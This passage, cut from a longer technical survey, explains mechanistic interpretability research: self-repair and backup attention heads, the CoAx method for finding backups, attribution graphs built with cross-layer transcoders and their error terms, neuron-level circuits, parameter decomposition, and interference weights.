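Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in 2022 and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

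The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then measured its total effect by replacing the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

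The reason was a change in later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear relation between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation at that depth came from MLPs that had stopped suppressing the answer, not from attention layers taking over.

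McGrath and colleagues use a small model to separate the two processes. The output is y = x + f, where x is a component that normally equals the input u, and f is a later component that can read x. Removing x can leave y unchanged in two ways. In the first, f = −x, so f always cancels x and the output is 0 with or without x. In the second, f is 0 while x is working and becomes u when x is missing, so the output is u with or without x. Ablation gives x a total effect of zero in both cases, even though x's signal never reaches the output in the first case and x supplies the whole output in the second until it is removed.

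It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

### How much of the repair is rescaling

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text, because removing a whole layer is a large intervention and factual recall is a narrow task. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

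Many late heads in several model families showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to so much that removing a useful head raised the correct token's logit. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia showed repair, even though no later component could have compensated, because that model's last MLP layer runs in parallel with the attention heads.

The explanation is LayerNorm, the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S, before the model computes its logits. A useful head often pushes the stream in the same direction as other components do. Removing it makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the change in the logit is

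Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss. In a head that Rushing and Nanda chose because it shows the effect well, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. This rose to 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

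Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda calculated this after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and treat it as a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount whenever repair is incomplete. They give no comparable averages for later heads and MLPs, which account for the rest of the repair.

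Rushing and Nanda show that MLPs contribute to self-repair through what they call anti-erasure. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Often a few neurons account for most of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens, so researchers could not add a fixed set of neurons to the circuit.

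Rescaling matters less for the indirect-object task because it multiplies the existing logit difference, and a 2% change in a difference of 2.57 is only 0.05. When Gong and colleagues held the scale at its normal value in every layer, the backup heads' effect still grew 81% as much.

### Dormant heads or standing counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that a later component always responds to an earlier one by a fixed proportion, not only when the earlier one fails, as the word "backup" suggests. Ablation reveals this response by making an unusually large change. Earlier studies removed a component and then looked for whatever changed, which makes an ordinary response look like one that occurs only after removal. They also relied on direct effects on the logits, a measure that becomes less reliable further from the output. The paper says this is why every compensating component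 found so far is in a late layer.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues fits this argument. As they turned the three name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average size of the backups' outputs rose to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times normal. The damage from removing a backup grew just as steadily. If the backups acted only after the name movers failed, one would expect little change until the name movers were almost fully off.

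There is also evidence that layers counteract each other in models that nobody has ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream and found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's contribution, so weakening one layer would also weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. This pattern appeared in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism doesn't explain its backup heads.

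Rushing and Nanda suggest another explanation for the name movers. A signal in the residual stream may indicate that a name still needs to be copied. Several heads can respond to this signal, and the first to do so also cancels it. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names too. The backups also do this in ordinary text, so it is part of their normal behavior. The explanation doesn't fit every kind of head, because the model did not seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads or previous token heads.

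*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, and copy suppression fell almost to zero. When the study instead left the heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads, copy suppression still weakened, but the backups hardly responded, and some did slightly less than before. A search that tested only the direct edges from a main head to its possible backups would therefore miss most of the response. Either the effect of removing a head reaches the backups through other components, or the backups respond only when several routes change together.

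### Redundancy and the ranking of components

Repair is rarely complete, which Rushing and Nanda find somewhat reassuring. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a search may still find them even if ablation understates their effects. But repair can be nearly complete on narrow tasks. On the indirect-object task, removing a direct contribution of 2.52 caused a net drop of only 0.28, so repair made up for 89% of the loss.

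In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) shows how redundancy can distort a ranking of components even without dormant backups. He trained small transformers with 16 heads and 4 MLP layers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those used in training. He ranked the 20 components by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when he ablated each one alone. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 on reversal. On sorting, the correlation averaged 0.27 over ten training runs and was −0.18 in one of them.

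Ye calls components with large gradients but small individual effects "gradient bloats". Removing one of them during sorting reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8. He describes this as 14 times the damage that single ablations predict, but that ratio compares the whole group with one average component. With about 3.5 such heads per run, adding up their individual effects would already give a ratio of 3.5, so the excess due to redundancy is probably closer to fourfold.

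Ye's joint test suggests that these components matter as a group, although he concludes that gradients overvalue them. On sorting, removing two of them did more harm on average than removing two of the "hidden heroes", which have small gradients and large individual effects. The gradients indicated the group's importance, but single ablation, the standard Ye judged them by, did not. He used weight gradients, not the activation gradients of attribution patching, and did not test pretrained models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the search methods used on language models.

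### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, looks for backups in the way that Mueller suggested, by removing the main heads and testing the others, and compares the result with the intact model. The researcher first chooses a primary set, P, such as the three name movers. All other heads are candidates. The procedure for each candidate u is:

1. Run the intact model, remove u, and record how the logits change.
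2. Remove P from the model and record the new logits.
3. Remove u as well, and record how the logits change from step 2.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities of the intact model and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, because it leaves the predictions as they were, and changes to likely tokens count more than changes to unlikely ones. If V is this measure and z is the logits after removing whatever the subscript names, the score is

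CoAx(u) = V(z_P − z_{P and u}) − V(z_intact − z_u)

A head's score is positive if removing it changes the output more once P is gone, and zero if the head is equally important with and without P. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 passes through the prompts in addition to the intact run, and it doesn't need gradients.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to a whole class of simpler scores. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and let b be the activation of a backup head, normally 1. The strength of the correct answer is

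q + (1 − q) · b

A third quantity, n, is the activation of an irrelevant head, which is also 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. While q is 1, the formula gives 1 whatever b is. The backup and the irrelevant head then have the same activation, zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so no score that uses only these three measurements can distinguish them. When q is 0, the answer's strength equals b, and removing the backup reduces it to 0. For values of 0 and 1, the formula is an OR gate whose inputs are the primary set and the backup.

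Conditioning on the primary set also avoids testing every combination of heads. Take a primary set of two heads, s and t. The effect of removing u after both of them is

E(u) + I(s, u) + I(t, u) + I(s, t, u)

where E(u) is the effect of removing u alone, the next two terms are its pairwise interactions, and the last is whatever part of the three heads' joint effect no single head or pair explains. The effect of u after the removal is the effect of removing all three heads minus the effect of removing s and t. Every term without u appears in both and cancels. In an OR gate with three inputs, only the last term is not zero, and it makes the backup visible.

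With three primary heads, the sum has seven interaction terms, and one comparison measures them all together. It doesn't show which terms matter, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. In the indirect-object circuit, the higher-order terms seem to add little. A version that measured only pairs found the backup heads almost as well but needed twice as many runs.

### How well the method finds the known backups

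The main test ranks the 141 candidate heads and checks whether the eight published backups come near the top. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
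| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| AtP* after the removal minus AtP* before | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| Attention to the indirect object in the intact model | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |

Most of CoAx's performance comes from comparing the two conditions, since taking the same difference between two AtP* scores does almost as well. The result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Conditioning on these groups gave an average of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

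Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are published backups, and only six of the top twenty. The best score in the intact model is also higher than the 0.665 that Gong and colleagues use for comparison. Their proof covers activations, gradients and single ablations, but not attention patterns or which heads tend to be active together, and both of these identify the backups well without removing anything. However, the attention score requires knowing that name movers attend to the indirect object, and the activity score requires knowing which heads are the name movers.

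The score that reached 0.971 has an unfair advantage because it measures how much each head's direct contribution changes after the name movers are removed, which is close to how Wang and colleagues identified the backups. It also requires the right and wrong answers, which CoAx doesn't need. To avoid depending on the published labels, Gong and colleagues made a second list from attention, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. This list contained five weak name-copying heads, three of which were published backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on it, and the direct-contribution score reached 0.985.

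### Completing the circuit

Repairing an incomplete circuit is a separate aim from finding the published heads. Gong and colleagues started with a circuit that lacked the backup heads, removed the name movers, and compared the fall in the circuit's logit difference with the fall in the full model's. The gap is the circuit's incompleteness. They then added eight heads chosen by different methods.

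| Circuit | Incompleteness | Published backups among the added heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.47 | – |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.25 on average |
| Published circuit | 0.30 | 8 |
| CoAx | 0.24 | 4 |
| Ablation after removal, without subtraction | 0.18 | 1 |

CoAx halves the gap, but the simpler score closes more of it even though only one of the heads it selects is a published backup. Either important backups are missing from the published list, or a circuit can match this one response with heads that do something else. Gong and colleagues favour the second explanation for the simpler score. As evidence, they removed each selected group along with the name movers and compared the effect with that of removing the published backups instead. The logit difference was off by an average of 1.71 for the simpler score and 0.99 for CoAx, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads. CoAx's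 selection was the closest of the three, but its error was still large given that removing all the name movers and published backups lowers the logit difference by 1.30.

Nobody has identified the backups in the eight other models, which range from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, so Gong and colleagues used a different test. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The four strongest induction heads formed the primary set. Each method chose ten more heads to remove with them, and its score was the damage relative to removing ten random heads instead. Removing the heads CoAx chose did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing random ones, depending on the model. CoAx averaged 6.70 across model families, while AtP* averaged 6.86 using only the intact model. A method can score well on this test by choosing heads that matter for the task, whether or not they are backups.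 Gong and colleagues had rejected damage as a way to recognise backups on the indirect-object task.

A more direct test measured how much each head repairs. It removed a primary set of heads, froze one other head at its normal output, and recorded how much performance fell because that head could not respond. The test used GPT-2 small, with four kinds of primary set and three prompt formats for each, giving 12 cases. CoAx's ranking of heads agreed with the ranking by measured repair in 11 of them, but only weakly, with a mean correlation of 0.123. Even for the name movers, the mean was only 0.204. CoAx is therefore better for shortlisting possible backups than for estimating how much each head repairs.

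The researcher also has to know the primary set beforehand. The set can be incomplete, since one name mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. Self-repair can make the primary heads hard to find too. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by their direct effects, but a search based on total effects might have missed the heads that CoAx needs as input.

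### Whether an idle component belongs in the circuit

Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit, as their completeness criterion requires. Leaving them out matters most to someone who wants to change the model. An auditor might disable an unwanted behaviour's circuit and conclude that the model can no longer produce the behaviour, although the omitted backup heads can take over. Gong and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should also cover how the model redistributes the work when part of the circuit fails.

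One argument for leaving out idle components is that most circuits are meant to explain how the model produced a particular output. A head that did nothing on a prompt didn't help produce that output, just as Billy's late rock didn't break the bottle. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a network into a state that no input would cause, so the response may reveal more about the intervention than about normal computation. LayerNorm rescaling, for example, repairs damage as a side effect of arithmetic and has no particular connection to names. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding backups. GPT-2 small still favours the right name after losing all eleven name movers and backups, so further removals would probably expose more heads to include.

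McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the component that acts in the intact network is responsible for the behaviour or whether the components that compensate for its loss are, and suggest that formal theories of causation might help. Much of the disagreement goes away if researchers state the conditions their claim covers. A circuit can leave out idle backups if the claim is that its heads produce the answer on these prompts, but it must include them if the claim is that removing its heads removes the behaviour. GPT-2 small's backups are a poor example of idle components because, as a group, they contribute 0.57 to the intact network's logit difference of 2.57, more than a fifth. Even an account limited to normal operation therefore has reason to include some of them.

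## Attribution graphs and the computation left in their error terms

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP layers. These units are easy to intervene on but hard to describe, because one layer does many unrelated things. Single neurons are smaller, but many of them also respond to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's activations in terms of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A circuit built from recognisable features can show what information passes along an edge. But the features never reproduce the activations perfectly, so the graph includes the remainder as error terms.

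### From autoencoders to transcoders

Marks and colleagues, whose circuit for numbered lists Mueller extended, built what they called sparse feature circuits in 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, which rewrite an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + ε

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and ε is whatever the features fail to reconstruct (leaving out a constant term). Marks and colleagues treated ε as a node in its own right and scored it alongside the features. This keeps the remainder in the calculation even though nobody knows what it represents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow the same practice when they test SAE circuits.

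An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, not the computation that leads to the next point. Features before an MLP layer affect those after it through the layer's nonlinear computation, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. Researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from its input using sparse features, which makes the connection from one feature to the input of the next linear.

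Anthropic's method for tracing circuits, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), uses a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. The encoder matrix E and the decoder matrices D are learned. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty for active features.

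Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to several layers, which shortens the graph because models often amplify the same signal layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT replaced with features in the first layer. However, the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the CLT's graph leaves this out if the model really does it.

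Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. When the largest CLT for 18L replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average text. The graphs need error terms because the model with the CLT is a poor substitute for the original.

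### Building and pruning a graph

An attribution graph describes how the model produced one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream. They then replace the MLP layers with the CLT, holding these recorded values fixed. At every layer and token position, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

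The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. For an edge from feature s to feature t, the weight is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t

where a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. The matrix J carries a signal from layer ℓ to t's layer and token position. It adds up every route through residual connections and attention heads, but leaves out routes through other MLP layers, because those routes appear in the graph as separate steps.

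Suppose feature s is in layer 3 and feature t is in layer 6 at the same position. If one unit of s adds 0.5 to t's input through layer 3, adds 0.2 through layer 4 and subtracts 0.1 through layer 5, the total is 0.6. If s has an activation of 2, the edge from s to t has a weight of 1.2. Apart from thresholds and constant terms, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, because everything between features is linear. The drawback is that the graph shows what the attention heads moved from one position to another but not why they attended there.

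An attribution graph can show a kind of redundancy that ablating one input at a time misses. If two inputs each push a feature well over its threshold, removing either one might leave the feature active, but the graph still has an edge from each input to the feature.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is to prune. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

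B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the algorithm ignores signs, the layer-5 head would count as influential even though its direct and indirect effects, +3 and −3, cancel.

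Different thresholds gave the following graphs for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness here is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from the remaining features and embeddings, and anything pruned counts as error.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
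| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### From "Digital" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with another invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG". They group features with similar roles by hand to make the graph readable. For example, they group three features that respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, because all that matters on this prompt is that the word begins with D.

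The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each word whose initial is still missing from the acronym. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote outputs beginning with D. Features for "Analytics" activate features that promote outputs with A as the second letter, and features for "Group" activate features that promote outputs ending in G. The D and A features feed into features that promote outputs beginning with "DA". All of these lead to features for "DAG" and then to the output token. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry to the output without another MLP step.

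The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the N is why the model should start with the next word. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly changes where heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of a group's activations in the real model. Reversing the features for any of the three words suppressed the features for its letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed the "DA" group. But reversing the group for a middle A barely changed the output. That group contains one feature, compared with six in the group for an initial D. The effect on the output appeared only when the researchers multiplied the feature's activation by −5. They often needed interventions this strong, and they suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

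### What the tests measure

The CLTs reconstruct most of the MLP activity. The largest CLT on 18L had an average normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token, and the largest on Haiku had 21.7%, with 235. These errors compound in a graph because each step of a path can lose influence to an error term. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets 80% from an embedding and 20% from another error. Completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence on the output comes from the prompt.

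Ameisen and colleagues call this second figure the replacement score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the CLT's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer gave nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their paths tend to be longer, so more of them begin at error nodes.

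The intervention tests give moderate support to the edges. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured how the downstream features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence assigned by the graph. Some of this agreement is nearly automatic because, when attention patterns stay fixed, an edge describes the linear connection between two features, so changing the first is almost certain to change the second as predicted. The tests are more informative about whether the effect then continues along the path as the graph predicts.

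The local replacement model matches the original model's response to changes less reliably across more layers. When the researchers made the same small change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. They were worse with larger cross-layer transcoders, even though these reconstruct activations better.

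Predictions about particular mechanisms were often roughly right. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the sum and others estimate its size. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

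None of these figures measures how well the simplified diagrams explain the model. Ameisen and colleagues left the diagrams out of their sufficiency tests because the diagrams omit dull but necessary features, such as those that detect a maths problem. The researchers also chose case studies of behaviours in which attention was not the crucial step, and say they found many others for which the graphs were "essentially useless".

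### Where tracing stops

An error node can have edges to any later feature and to the output, but it has no incoming edges, because it is the recorded difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and nothing in the graph computes it. Suppose an MLP multiplies its input by 3, but the transcoder has learned only to multiply by 2. With an input of 1, the MLP gives 3 and the transcoder gives 2, so the error is 1. The graph traces two-thirds of the output back to the input and the rest only to the error node, although all of it came from the input. If a researcher then sets the input to 0, the real output falls to 0, but the graph predicts 1 because it holds the error fixed.

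Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes obscure the whole computation. They asked the model for a macro that searches a computer for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled words and random capitals. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active where its reply began, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. The CLT was probably trained on little text of this kind. Its reconstruction is likely to be worst on unusual prompts, such as disguised requests, which someone checking a model's safety would want to understand.

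A larger dictionary of features reduces the error but can make the features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features became narrower as the CLT grew.

The graph can also miss computation that switches features off, because by default it includes only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but they aren't in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with the invented Michael Batkin. Conmy and colleagues' toy OR gate has the same problem if its neurons serve as the nodes. The ReLU in its MLP layer outputs zero when both heads are on, so a graph of active neurons contains neither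 the gate nor its inputs.

### Tracing neurons directly

The simplest way to eliminate reconstruction error is to use the model's own activations. Arora and colleagues use MLP neurons as nodes and argue that earlier researchers gave up on them too soon. Many comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neuron activations before that step gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

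Arora and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "The parents", after which "are" should be more likely than "is". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced all the others with their averages on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness. Removing those 200 also removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

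When integrated gradients were used for ranking, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The gap closed with RelP, which changes the backward pass. SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs, multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds σ(z) at its recorded value. At z = 1, σ(z) and the function's output are both 0.73, so the output would drop by 0.73 if z fell to zero. A linear estimate using the ordinary gradient, 0.93, overstates this drop, while RelP gives it exactly. RelP also holds attention patterns and rescaling factors constant, and halves the gradient where two signals multiply, as GIM does. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

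The SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes, so a single node might hold a great deal of unexplained activity. Neuron circuits matched them without using error terms. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than CLT features, but they kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team did not test the same gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons.

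A circuit with few nodes can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and also selected edges, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. Because only neurons are nodes in these circuits, the attention layers keep running in the test whether or not anyone has explained them.

Arora and colleagues examined one question in more detail, taken from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which a model can answer by first identifying Texas and then recalling Austin. The search returned 257 neurons in Llama. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to the feature groups in Haiku. Changing the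 activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name capitals of other states. In most of 50 questions of this type, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

Choosing neurons whose descriptions fit the expected steps risks circularity, although the interventions are evidence that the chosen neurons matter. The account leaves out the other 234 neurons in the circuit.

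In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire make a broader case with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP units. Removing the weakest 92.2% of those units' neuron activations on every forward pass raised loss by 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits it took part in, and found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

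AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. A judge model given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to tell apart than passages on related subjects. A stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, and this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Their evidence is strongest for high activations, so it supports using neurons to explain large effects more than small ones.

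### Splitting the weights

Features and neurons both describe activations. Goodfire argues that even a complete description of activations would not explain how the network computes them, and that researchers should take apart the weights instead. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the resulting pieces, called parameter components, should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

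The latest version of the method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). It writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how much of direction v is present in the input and writes that amount of u to the output. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, so adding Δ to that sum always gives the original matrix exactly. Several subcomponents can together form a larger component. For example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and triples another splits into two subcomponents. If an input has only the first coordinate, removing the second subcomponent doesn't change the output.

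Training has to split a language model into subcomponents, most of which are unnecessary on most inputs. It therefore checks that the network still gives the same output when many of the supposedly unnecessary ones are removed. The earlier method removed them at random. VPD also searches for the removals that change the output most.

If two subcomponents outside a proposed circuit have effects that cancel, the circuit passes a test that removes everything outside it. An adversarial test would remove only one of them and show that both are active. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that its results cast some doubt on the faithfulness of the subnetworks that most other methods find.

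Unlike MLP transcoders, VPD can also split attention layers into subcomponents. These typically span several heads, so the head may not be the natural unit of attention. The study builds attribution graphs with the important subcomponents as nodes, but warns that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the computation behind it.

So far the evidence comes from a small language model with 67 million parameters. The VPD study edited the model's behaviour by changing subcomponents by hand. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project by someone else, fine-tuned the same model through selected subcomponents. Results improved immediately after a switch to the subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. That suggests the subcomponent had been labelled correctly, though it is a single exploratory case. The VPD study describes the approach as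 more or less ready for larger models, but has yet to show that it gives equally clear subcomponents there.

### Large weights with no useful effect

If the weights contain the computation, we should be able to read connections from them without choosing a prompt. The natural measure of the connection between two features is the virtual weight, which is how strongly the vector one feature writes overlaps with the direction the other reads. It is the same on every prompt. But a model has far more features than dimensions in its residual stream, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. With three features in a plane, the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart. Each feature should pass on only its own signal, with a weight of 1, but in this arrangement it also has a weight of −0.5 to each of the other two.

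These unwanted connections are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt includes only the features active on that prompt, so it leaves out large weights between features that never occur together.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with a 4,096-token vocabulary and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, kept its error term, and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights.

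For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. Someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would start with it.

Reading whole paths would also have failed to give the answer, because the direct, attention and MLP paths each scored a different wrong token highest. "E" was the model's top prediction because it was the only continuation that all three paths scored fairly highly.

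To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

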